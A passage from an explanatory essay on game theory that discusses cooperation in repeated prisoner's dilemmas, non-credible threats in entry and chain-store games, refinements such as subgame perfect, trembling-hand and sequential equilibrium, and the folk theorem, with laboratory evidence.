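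Imitating tit-for-tat stops being worthwhile only near the end, when there is little future cooperation left to protect. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player, but not on the length of the game. If the game is long enough, the players therefore cooperate in most rounds.

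Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model. In one group, the players knew there was a 50% chance that their partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and they cooperated more than any other group. In another, the chance was 0.1%, and cooperation did not differ statistically from that in the ordinary ten-round games. People who played 200 single games, each with a new partner, cooperated least. Andreoni and Miller took these results as strong support for the model.

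People playing single games could not build reputations, yet Andreoni and Miller reported that some of them kept cooperating through all 200 games. The reputations in the repeated game therefore had some basis, since some people are inclined to cooperate, a tendency Andreoni and Miller call "homemade altruism".

Other evidence fits the model less well. Selten and Stoecker objected that it implies players will cooperate and then defect near the end even in their first repeated game, whereas their students had to learn this pattern. A defender could answer that players start with wrong beliefs about how common cooperators are and then correct them, but the model would then also need a theory of learning.

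In 2015, Cox and colleagues ran another test, using a version of the game in which one player moves first in each round. According to Embrey and colleagues, the first movers could see how their partners had played in an earlier experiment. This removed much of the uncertainty that reputation depends on, so cooperation should have fallen, but it rose. Embrey and colleagues also removed the most cooperative students from their simulations of the easy eight-round game, and cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster.

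### Being satisfied with almost the best payoff

The economist Roy Radner suggested in 1986 that players may accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by switching strategies.

When both players use grim trigger for 100 rounds, the most either can gain by switching strategies is 2 points, by defecting only in round 100. That averages 0.02 points a round. If players ignore gains that small, cooperating to the end is an approximate equilibrium. The gain per round shrinks as the game gets longer.

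This idea allows too many outcomes. A player who stops cooperating one round before the other never gains more than 2, so every shared stopping round is also an approximate equilibrium, and the concept can't be used to predict when cooperation will end.

In the data from Embrey and colleagues, many thresholds in the easy eight-round game paid almost the same, given how the other students played. The best threshold fell from round 7 or 8 at the start of the session to round 5 or 6 at the end, but students who chose another popular one lost little. They had little reason to change, which may be why cooperation lasted. In the difficult eight-round game, always defecting was the best strategy at both the start and the end, and by the last game it was also the most common. The equilibrium strategy was therefore good advice in the difficult game but not in the easy one.

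Friedman and Oprea (2012) compared eight-round games with games in which players could change their move at any moment. Cooperation was much higher in the continuous version, where a player who defects first gains only until the other reacts. Radner's idea of epsilon-equilibrium explains this well.

People do respond to some small gains, though. In the easy eight-round game, defecting in the last round against a cooperator adds 12 points to a total of around 400, and experienced players rarely passed up the chance. Small differences seem to matter less when players choose how long to cooperate, because they cannot tell in advance which plan will earn more points.

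### Players with limited memory

In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman modeled the players as simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, rather than as unlimited reasoners. A machine needs only two states to play tit-for-tat, but it needs about 100 to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. If both players must use machines with fewer states than there are rounds, neither machine can count to the last round, and mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

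People can easily count to ten, however, so the limit on counting does not apply to the experiments. Cooperative equilibria also exist for machines that are large enough to count, but they depend on complicated sequences of moves, so Halpern doubts that they explain why people cooperate.

Halpern's own explanation, developed with the computer scientist Rafael Pass, deducts points for using memory instead of limiting how much players can use. It also discounts later payoffs by another factor of δ, a number below 1, each round. Without this deduction for memory, the best response to tit-for-tat is to play tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect. Defecting gains 2 points, which are worth 2δᴺ at the start of a game of N rounds, but the player has to keep track of the round number. However small the deduction for doing so, it exceeds the gain if the game is long enough, and then both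 players playing tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

With δ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, the gain is worth about 0.00005 points, so almost any cost of counting would outweigh it. With ten rounds, the gain is worth about 0.7 points. It would be worth more in a laboratory game, because nobody discounts payoffs that steeply over a few minutes, so the cost of counting to ten would have to be even larger to outweigh it. The experiments also suggest that people keep count, since their defections cluster in the last few rounds. The model may describe very long interactions, but it does not explain the results of ten-round games.

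### What the experiments cannot separate

Reputation and approximate best responses therefore explain the experiments better than limited memory does. The first two are hard to tell apart because both imply more cooperation when always defecting has a small basin of attraction.

Unselfish preferences are even harder to isolate. Selten and Stoecker argued that concern for others cannot explain the general pattern, because people who defect near the end are putting money first. This is a good argument about those people, but not about people who never defect first. Few people seem to cooperate unconditionally, however. The most cooperative student in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues defected at least 34 times.

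When Mao and colleagues asked players to explain their choices, some steady cooperators mentioned the other person's welfare, and others mentioned fairness or guilt. Several thought cooperating was in their own interest over such a long experiment, and some gave no reason. They all made much the same moves, so their choices do not show which motive they had. A selfish player in the reputation model does not need to know the motive, because it is enough that some partners will cooperate until betrayed, whether from kindness, habit or a mistake.

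Defenders of the prediction may be right that the experimenters wrote down the wrong payoffs for the steady cooperators. But wrong payoffs do not explain why the prediction failed for the majority, who moved towards whatever paid more and still cooperated for six or more rounds out of ten. Defecting from the start would have earned them less money, because so many of their partners were steady cooperators.

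## Threats that nobody would carry out: an entry game and a prisoner's dilemma played twice

In the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, Nash equilibrium rules out cooperation that people often manage. In other games it is too permissive, allowing play that depends on a threat nobody would carry out. A simple example involves two firms, each of which moves at most once.

### The entry game

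An entrant decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either accommodates, which gives each firm 2, or fights a price war, which gives each firm 0. The incumbent's strategy is its plan for what to do after entry. In the table, the entrant's payoff comes first.

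| | Accommodate if entered | Fight if entered |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the entrant to enter and the incumbent to accommodate, since either firm would lose by changing alone. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for the entrant to stay out and the incumbent to plan to fight. The entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the incumbent can't gain by changing its plan, because it gets 5 whatever it plans as long as the entrant stays out.

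The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out is hard to believe. If the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would get 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, so it would accommodate. An entrant who can work this out will enter. The incumbent's plan to fight is a non-credible threat, one that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

The Nash condition does not capture this because it weights an action's payoff by the probability that the player will have to take that action. If the entrant enters with probability e, planning to accommodate earns the incumbent 2e more on average than planning to fight. When e is zero, the plans earn the same, so every plan is a best response.

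Osborne explains in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* that treating players as choosing whole strategies at the start assumes they cannot change their plans as events unfold. If the incumbent were committed to fighting, staying out would be sensible, but in the entry game the incumbent can change its mind.

An incumbent may be able to buy such a commitment. Suppose it first spends 1 on spare capacity, which adds 3 to its payoff in a price war and is otherwise useless. Fighting now gives it 2 and accommodating gives it 1, so it would fight. The entrant stays out, and the incumbent gets 4 instead of 2. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, makes a similar point about meritless lawsuits that people bring in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff who pays some of the costs early can make the threat of going to court credible.

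### A prisoner's dilemma with a punishing move

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players have no punishment harsh enough to support cooperation. We can make threats matter by adding a third move, punish, which lowers its user's payoff by 1 and leaves the other player with −2. If both punish, each gets −3.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
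| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −2, −1 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Punish** | −1, −2 | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

Defecting strictly dominates punishing, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium if the players meet once. Now suppose they play twice. Each plans to cooperate in round 1, then to defect in round 2 if the other player cooperated and punish if the other player defected.

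If both follow this plan, each gets 3 + 1 = 4. A player who defects in round 1 gets 5 and is then punished, so the total is at most 5 − 2 = 3. A player who cooperates in round 1 will face a defector in round 2 and can do no better than to defect as well. A player who punishes in round 1 gets −1 and cannot make up the loss in round 2. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate in round 1.

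The threat would work just as well over 100 rounds. Suppose both players plan to cooperate for 99 rounds, defect in the last, and punish any earlier defection in every remaining round. Each then gets 298. The best a player can do by departing from this plan is to defect in round 99, which gives 297.

But nobody would want to punish in the last round. Suppose that in the two-round game Row defects in round 1 while Column cooperates. Column's plan is to punish Row in round 2. That would give Column −1, whereas defecting would give 1, and there is no third round for the punishment to affect. If Row expects Column to see this, Row will defect in both rounds and get 6.

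### Subgame perfect equilibrium

In a 1965 article in German about competition between a few firms, Selten proposed a remedy called subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the part of a game that follows a point where everyone knows everything that has happened so far.

In the entry game, the incumbent's choice after entry is a subgame with one player, and its only equilibrium is to accommodate, so the entrant enters. In the twice-played prisoner's dilemma, round 2 is a subgame after any play in round 1, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. By backward induction, the players defect in round 1 too. Each gets 2 instead of 4 because neither can make a believable threat.

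A threat can survive this test if the stage game has several equilibria. According to Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, it is well known that a finitely repeated game has only stage-game equilibria in every round of a subgame perfect equilibrium if each player gets the same payoff in all equilibria of the stage game. When the payoffs differ, players can threaten to switch to a worse equilibrium. Yang and Rinard give this example, which the players play twice:

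| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

Up with Left is an equilibrium that gives Row 3, and Down with Right is an equilibrium that gives Row 1. A threat about round 2 can make Row play Down against Left in round 1 for a payoff of 2, even though Up would give 3. The players will play Up and Left in round 2 if Row complies, but Down and Right if Row plays Up in round 1. Row gets 2 + 3 = 5 by complying and 3 + 1 = 4 by refusing. Column always gets 1, so Column loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

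Subgame perfection can also be questionable when a subgame has several equilibria, because it assumes that all the players expect the same one. Slantchev (2008), in *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, describes a game in which player 1 can stop at once and get 6. If player 1 continues, player 2 can stop, which gives 8 to player 1 and 6 to player 2. If player 2 also continues, players 1 and 3 each pick one of two options, trying to match. If they match, each gets 7 and player 2 gets 10. If they don't, nobody gets anything.

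In every subgame perfect equilibrium, player 1 continues. If everyone expects players 1 and 3 to match, player 2 continues and player 1 gets 7. If everyone expects them to choose at random, player 2 stops and player 1 gets 8. But suppose player 1 sees no way to coordinate and fears that player 2 is more optimistic. Player 1 then expects player 2 to continue and expects only 3.5 from the last stage, so stopping at once is better. None of these beliefs is irrational, but they don't agree.

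The case against the threats in the entry game and the twice-played prisoner's dilemma is much stronger because it does not depend on how players interpret surprises, which is what critics of backward induction dispute. After entry, the incumbent makes the last move of the game, so accommodating is best whatever it thinks of the entrant. Likewise, defecting in round 2 is best for Column whatever Row does.

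### Twenty towns

Selten soon found a game in which his remedy seemed wrong. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974, published in 1978) describes a chain with a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to enter the market, and if it does, the chain either accommodates or fights it. The payoffs in each town are those of the entry game, and every firm sees what happened in the earlier towns.

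In town 20, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it will accommodate and the firm will enter. The last firm will enter whatever happens in town 19, so the chain gains nothing by fighting there. The same argument applies to each earlier town. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 firms enter, and the chain accommodates every time and gets 40 in total.

Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, mentions one of the other Nash equilibria, in which the chain would always fight and nobody ever enters, which gives the chain 100. Subgame perfection excludes it for the same reason as in the single entry game. With 20 towns, though, it seems sensible for the chain to fight early on and naive to always accommodate.

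Fighting one entrant costs the chain 2, and each later firm it scares off is worth 3. Suppose that fighting in town 1 would make each of the other 19 firms 4 percentage points more likely to stay out. The chain would gain 19 × 0.04 × 3 = 2.28 on average, which is more than the cost. Backward induction implies that fighting has no effect on later firms, even after the chain has fought ten entrants in a row.

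Selten found no mistake in the argument, but he concluded that well-informed players could not be expected to follow the theory in this game. He proposed that people make decisions on different levels of rationality, so someone can understand a game's solution and still not act on it.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed changing the theory for finite games where players see every earlier move. Rosenthal argued that each player should treat such a game as a one-person decision problem, assigning their own probabilities to every later move and working backwards to find the choice that is best on average. A chain that thinks fighting has a 4-point effect would then fight in town 1. This is reasonable advice for someone who has such probabilities, but it doesn't explain where they come from or require different players'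 beliefs to agree.

Others kept the solution concept and changed the game. If there is a tiny chance that the chain likes fighting, even a chain that doesn't may fight early on to appear as if it does, as in the reputation models of the prisoner's dilemma. On this view, our intuition is about a richer game than Selten's. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) attributes the paradox to the assumption of persistent rationality, which requires players to expect equilibrium behaviour even at points that could be reached only through a long series of departures from it.

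The argument depends on this assumption much more here than in the single entry game. To show that fighting in town 1 is pointless, we need to know what 19 other firms will conclude from it.

### Selten's horse

Subgame perfection can also be too weak. In another of Selten's games, players 1 and 2 can each go across or down, and player 1 moves first. If both go across, the game ends and everyone gets 1. If either goes down, player 3 plays left or right without knowing which of them went down. The game is called Selten's horse because of the shape of its diagram.

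| | Player 3 plays left | Player 3 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes down** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes across, player 2 goes down** | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| **Both go across** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In what we can call the down equilibrium, player 1 goes down, player 3 plays right, and player 2 plans to go across. The payoffs are 3, 2 and 2. Player 1 would get only 1 by going across, player 3 would get 0 by playing left, and player 2 never gets to move. The equilibrium also holds if player 2 would go across with any probability p of at least one third, because player 1 would get 4 − 3p on average by going across.

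In the across equilibrium, players 1 and 2 both go across and player 3 plans to play left. Everyone gets 1, and player 1 or 2 would get 0 by going down instead. This is still an equilibrium if player 3 plans to play right with probability up to one quarter.

The down equilibrium has the same fault as the incumbent's threat. Player 3 plays right in this equilibrium, so if player 2 got to move, player 2 would get 4 by going down and only 1 by going across. Player 1, expecting this, would go across and hope for 4. Player 2's plan to go across is a best response only because player 2 never has to carry it out.

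Subgame perfection does not exclude this equilibrium, because the game has no subgames other than the whole game. Player 2's move cannot begin a subgame, since player 3 cannot tell whether they are responding to player 1 or player 2. Selten dealt with the problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) by introducing a stricter concept. He had called his 1965 concept "perfect", which he now admitted was premature, so he renamed it "subgame perfect" and gave the old name to the stricter one.

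### Trembling hands

The new concept is usually called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Selten assumed that players make mistakes, so that every move has at least a tiny probability and play can reach every part of the game. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these games with mistakes as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero.

We can test an equilibrium by asking whether each player's planned move would still be a best response if everyone, including that player at other points in the game, very rarely made mistakes. In the entry game, even a one-in-a-million chance of entry makes the incumbent prefer to accommodate, so the threat to fight fails the test.

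In the down equilibrium of the horse, player 1 will sometimes go across by mistake. Player 2 then moves, and since player 3 almost always plays right, player 2 gets nearly 4 by going down and 1 by going across. This equilibrium therefore fails too.

The across equilibrium passes because the definition requires only that some pattern of shrinking mistakes support it. Suppose player 1 goes down by mistake with probability a, and player 2 with probability b. Player 3's average payoff is (1 − a)b from planning to play left and 2a from planning to play right, so left is the better plan if player 2's mistakes are at least about twice as common as player 1's.

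If all mistakes were equally likely, player 3 would prefer to play right, and player 2 would then want to go down. In the only equilibrium that survives, player 3 plays right a quarter of the time. This makes player 2 indifferent, and so willing to go down on purpose about as often as by mistake, which is just often enough to make player 3 indifferent too.

Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and that all such equilibria are subgame perfect. In the horse game, though, an equilibrium that is not trembling-hand perfect gives all three players more than the one that is.

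Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, tested the game on students in Magdeburg. In each period, the students chose how often to make each move in 100 automated plays. Some groups of three stayed together throughout, and other students met new partners in each period. Players who met new partners for 50 periods received the down equilibrium's payoffs in 37% of plays and the across equilibrium's in 17%. In the fixed groups, which played for up to two hours, the figures were 73% and 10%.

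The students were not really playing the down equilibrium either, because player 2 most often planned to go down, which is not part of any equilibrium in which player 1 always goes down. Player 1 could have exploited this by always going across, but player 3 would then have got nothing from playing right and had a reason to switch to left.

If player 1 instead goes down half the time, the average payoffs are 3.5, 3 and 1, and neither of the other two players can gain by changing. By not being too greedy, player 1 gets more than in any equilibrium of the single game. Because the students played many times, their behavior is weak evidence about what they would do in a single play, but it does count against the idea that experience leads people to the trembling-hand answer. In the longer sessions with changing partners, the across outcome fell from 19% in the first 50 periods to 15% in the last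 50.

### Putting beliefs into the equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson's *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) offered another way to judge moves that players never expect to make. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, which are the probabilities that players assign to what has happened so far whenever they have to move. Each move must be part of the best strategy for the rest of the game, given the player's belief and the other players' strategies.

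Players must also use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to form their beliefs in any situation that has a positive probability in the equilibrium. For situations with zero probability, Kreps and Wilson borrowed a device from Selten. They took slightly different strategies in which every move has a positive probability, calculated beliefs from those, and found the limit of the beliefs as the strategies approached the equilibrium.

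In the horse, player 2 knows what has happened before moving, so going across cannot be optimal if player 3 will play right. This rules out the down equilibrium without assuming that anyone makes a mistake. The across equilibrium depends on what player 3 believes. If player 3 thinks that player 1 went down with probability μ, left gives an expected payoff of 1 − μ and right gives 2μ, so left is best when μ is at most one third. This is the same condition as before, but it now applies to a belief, which we can examine and argue about.

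Pimienta and Shen show in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that sequential and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium coincide except in games with special payoffs, such as exact ties. The entry game would be an exception if the incumbent had to choose between fighting and accommodating before seeing what the entrant did. Staying out and fighting would then be a sequential equilibrium, because an incumbent that believes the entrant will stay out is indifferent between its two choices. It would not be trembling-hand perfect, because any chance of entry makes fighting worse than accommodating.

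Kreps and Wilson claimed that a surprised player could always explain these beliefs by supposing that the others had been following different strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this is not always possible. Van Damme thinks the fault lies in the explanation, not the concept. If a player decides that the others have been following different strategies, it is odd to keep choosing a best response to the old ones.

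Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, raised the same doubts about sequential equilibrium as about backward induction. He proposed a weaker condition, which requires players to choose optimally only at points in the game that their own strategy does not rule out. This still excludes the threat in the entry game, because the incumbent's strategy does not rule out entry. But if the chain store's strategy is never to fight, the condition places no restriction on what it would do after fighting ten entrants.

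### Why the refinements kept coming

Once a solution depends on what players think after an unexpected move, theorists have to say which explanations of the move are reasonable, because the payoffs do not determine this.

For example, suppose the entrant in the entry game has a third option, entering with a bad product. This gives the entrant −1 whatever the incumbent does, so it would never choose it. The incumbent gets 1 by fighting a bad product and 0 by accommodating it, but can't tell which kind of entry it faces. Adding this option makes staying out for fear of a fight trembling-hand perfect, because the incumbent may believe that the entrant is more than twice as likely to enter by mistake with a bad product as with a good one.

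Van Damme describes a similar case and the remedy Myerson proposed in 1978, called proper equilibrium. It assumes that players make worse mistakes much less often. If the incumbent is going to fight, entering with a bad product is a worse mistake for the entrant than entering with a good one, so the incumbent should expect a good product and accommodate. This result is sensible, but it depends on an assumption about how people make mistakes that does not follow from rationality.

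Another approach is to treat a surprising move as deliberate. Suppose player 1 can either take 2 or play a game in which both players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose the first option, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1, and if both choose the second, these payoffs are reversed. In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the 2 because both players would choose the second option if they played the game. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, trembling-hand perfect and even proper, because player 2 can treat a refusal of the 2 as a slip and still expect player 1 to choose the second option. But player 2 could also reason that nobody gives up 2 to get 1, so player 1 must be aiming for 3, an argument called forward induction.

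Whether an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect can also depend on how the game is written down. An equilibrium may be perfect when the game is written as a sequence of moves but not when it is written as a table of strategies, and the reverse is also true. Part of the reason is that players who choose move by move may worry about their own later mistakes. In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for other people's mistakes but not their own. Blume and Meier's *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019) added another refinement 44 years after Selten's paper. Van Damme expects the search for a universal solution concept to continue, because the conditions that theorists want it to satisfy can conflict.

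Theorists usually assume that any threat in a perfect equilibrium of a repeated game is credible. Ernst Mohr argues in *On the Incredibility of Perfect Threats in Repeated Games* (1988) that this holds only if players are rational in different ways at different stages of the game. If their rationality stays the same throughout, the threat may not be credible.

A player would have to carry out a perfect threat only after someone has departed from the equilibrium, which the theory implies a rational player would not do. Yet the threat is worth carrying out only if everyone, including the player who departed, can be relied on to follow the equilibrium from then on. A defender of the theory can reply that one mistake is no reason to expect another, which is the assumption behind trembling hands.

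## The prisoner's dilemma with no known last round: too many equilibria

The argument for defecting in every round starts from the last round, so it fails if the players never know which round is last. Credible threats can then keep them cooperating in equilibrium, but they can also defect forever in equilibrium, or do almost anything in between. Nash equilibrium therefore predicts hardly anything in this game, whereas it predicts too little cooperation when the players know the last round.

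### Discounting

Payoffs in an endless game can add up to infinity, so theorists give later payoffs less weight. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Getting 3 in every round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Multiplying this total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round, here 3.

The discount factor can also be the chance that the game continues. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and players care equally about every payoff they receive. Round 2 takes place with probability δ and round 3 with probability δ², so players weight the rounds as they would under discounting. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2 if δ is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.99. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash already treated the two readings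 as equivalent in his comments on Flood and Dresher's trial.

People respond differently to different ways of producing the same discount factor, δ. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of producing a δ of 3/4. Students cooperated most when a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. In another version, they played four rounds for certain, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each time, before the random draws began. More students always defected in that version, although the condition for cooperation in equilibrium is the same for risk-neutral players.

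### Grim trigger

Suppose both players use grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each averages 3. A player who defects in round 1 gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, for an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. Defecting is not worthwhile if

3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Defecting later is no better, because the rest of the game looks the same from every round. So two grim players are in equilibrium if the game lasts at least two rounds on average.

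The threat is also credible. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever whatever happens, so each does best by defecting forever. The equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect. For the same reason, always defecting is a subgame perfect equilibrium at every δ.

Temporary punishment can also sustain cooperation. If both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then start cooperating again, a defector gets 5 + δ + δ² over three rounds instead of 3 + 3δ + 3δ². This deters defection if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. One round of punishment is never enough with these payoffs, because 5 + δ is greater than 3 + 3δ for every δ below 1.

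### Why tit-for-tat is an equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one

A tit-for-tat player copies your previous move, so there are only three plans to compare. You can always cooperate, for an average of 3, or always defect, for an average of 5 − 4δ. Or you can alternate, starting with defection, which gives you 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an average of 5/(1 + δ). The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* calculates the payoffs of a nearly identical player, who cooperates in round 1 and then alternates.

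Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if neither could average more than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation by always defecting or by alternating between defection and cooperation. Always defecting gains nothing if δ is at least 1/2, and alternating gains nothing if δ is at least 2/3, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 2/3. At a δ of 0.6, grim trigger can sustain cooperation but tit-for-tat can't, because a tit-for-tat player forgives too quickly to deter alternating.

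To see whether the punishment is credible, suppose Row defects once by mistake and both then follow tit-for-tat.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row** | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **Column** | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

In round 2, Column copies Row's defection while Row copies Column's cooperation, and they take turns punishing each other forever. From round 2, Column gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted average of 5/(1 + δ). If Column ignored the mistake and cooperated in round 2, both would cooperate from then on, and Column would average 3. Punishing is therefore worthwhile only if δ is at most 2/3, but the pair of strategies is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 2/3. When δ is above 2/3, Column does better by ignoring the mistake than by carrying out the punishment that is meant to deter defection.

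That leaves only δ = 2/3. If both players have just defected, tit-for-tat has them defect forever, and each gets 1 per round. A player who cooperated once instead would get 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, a discounted average of 2. So with these payoffs, both players using tit-for-tat is not a subgame perfect equilibrium at any δ.

### The folk theorem

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, that repetition makes many outcomes possible. The theorem concerns average payoffs that meet two conditions. They must be feasible, meaning that the players could produce them by dividing their time among the outcomes of the stage game. They must also give each player more than that player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible.

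Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state three versions of the theorem. In each, for any payoffs in the range covered, some equilibrium has exactly those average payoffs if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.

| Version | Payoffs covered | Kind of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Feasible and above minmax for every player | Nash |
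| Friedman (1971) | Feasible and better for every player than some equilibrium of the stage game | Subgame perfect |
| Fudenberg and Maskin | Same as the original, with an extra condition for three or more players | Subgame perfect |

The exact result assumes that the players can all see a random signal, such as a coin toss, and use it to choose among outcomes together. Without one, they can alternate between outcomes and get as close as they like to the intended payoffs.

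The proof of the original folk theorem generalises grim trigger. The players follow an agreed pattern, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. Departing brings a gain in one round and a loss in every later one, so it leaves the player worse off overall if δ is close enough to 1. But the punishment may hurt the players who carry it out as much as the offender, so the threat may not be credible.

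The economist James Friedman avoided this difficulty by having players switch to an equilibrium of the stage game after a departure, which nobody has a reason to refuse. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, this method can support every feasible average payoff above the minmax, because the minmax payoff and the equilibrium payoff are both 1. It supports fewer in the version with a third move, punish, from the previous section. The stage game's equilibrium there still gives each player 1, but a player who uses punish can hold the other to −2. An average of 0 each is above that minmax payoff, but Friedman's method cannot support it because it is below the equilibrium payoff.

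In Fudenberg and Maskin's equilibrium for two players, both respond to a departure from the agreed pattern by using their harshest moves against each other for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the pattern. If either player departs during the punishment, it starts again. Each player accepts the punishment because completing it restores the higher payoffs.

This does not always work for three or more players. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players each pick one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives a player less than 1/4 on average, whatever the value of δ.

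Let α be the lowest average payoff in any such equilibrium. Whatever the players plan for a round, at least one of them can get at least 1/4 on average in that round by choosing well, and then gets at least α in the rest of the game. So α is at least (1 − δ)/4 + δα, and therefore at least 1/4. The punishers cannot hurt the offender without hurting themselves equally. The theorem's extra condition rules out such cases by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the players can reward each punisher separately afterwards.

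### What the theorem allows in the standard game

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the feasible pairs of average payoffs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (1, 1), (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0). Removing every pair that gives either player a payoff of 1 or less leaves a smaller figure with corners at (1, 1), (1, 4⅓), (3, 3) and (4⅓, 1). Every pair inside it can be reached in some subgame perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

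Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose Column always cooperates, Row defects in every second round, and both will defect forever if either departs from this pattern. Row averages about 4 per round and Column about 1.5. Column is most tempted to defect in a round when Row cooperates. Defecting then would give Column 5 in that round but only 1 in every later round, so Column does better by keeping to the pattern if δ is at least 0.85.

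In other games, the players can get stuck in an equilibrium that is far worse for everyone than any equilibrium of the stage game.

### Whether this is a failure

In every Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma that lasts exactly 100 rounds, both players defect in every round on the equilibrium path. If the game instead lasts 100 rounds on average, with no known last round, the players may in equilibrium always cooperate, never cooperate, cooperate in alternate rounds, or follow a pattern that favors one of them. Observing any of these patterns would not show that the players were out of equilibrium.

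Game theorists have complained about the number of equilibria. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey published in 2018, quotes Jean Tirole, who calls them "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin, who by 1993 found the theory "somewhat disappointing" because it made no sharp predictions. Stricter solution concepts do not help much. Subgame perfection rules out the empty threat in the entry game, but the threats here are credible.

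Uncertainty about the partner doesn't settle which outcome to expect either. In the reputation model, a small chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player leads to cooperation in a game with a known last round. But Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the outcome depends on which kind of unusual player the partner might be. By varying the kind, they could get arbitrarily close to any average payoffs that are better for both players than mutual defection, however small the chance of meeting such a player.

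The usual reply is that the theorem describes what is possible, while history and social norms determine which possibility occurs. The economist Franklin Fisher took this view of competition between a few firms. He took the theorem to mean that costs and demand alone do not determine what firms will do, so economists have to study the setting in which the firms operate. Similarly, one group of traders may honour their debts and another may not, even if both face the same payoffs. Each practice lasts because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it.

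This is a fair defence of Nash equilibrium as a description of settled behaviour, but it leaves the concept unable to predict from payoffs alone what players will do, as it was supposed to. Economists often add the assumption that players will find an equilibrium that is best for them as a group. Nothing in the theorem supports that assumption, and experiments have since tested it.

### Would the players forgive a defection?

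Grim trigger is also vulnerable to renegotiation. After a defection, it requires both players to defect forever for 1 a round each, although they could still cooperate for 3 each. If they can talk, both would prefer to agree to cooperate again. But a player who expects that agreement can defect, collect 5, and return to 3 a round without being punished.

Subgame perfection does not cover this problem because it applies only to changes of strategy by one player at a time, and here both players change together. In 1989, several economists, including Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, proposed stricter criteria for equilibria that would survive such renegotiation.

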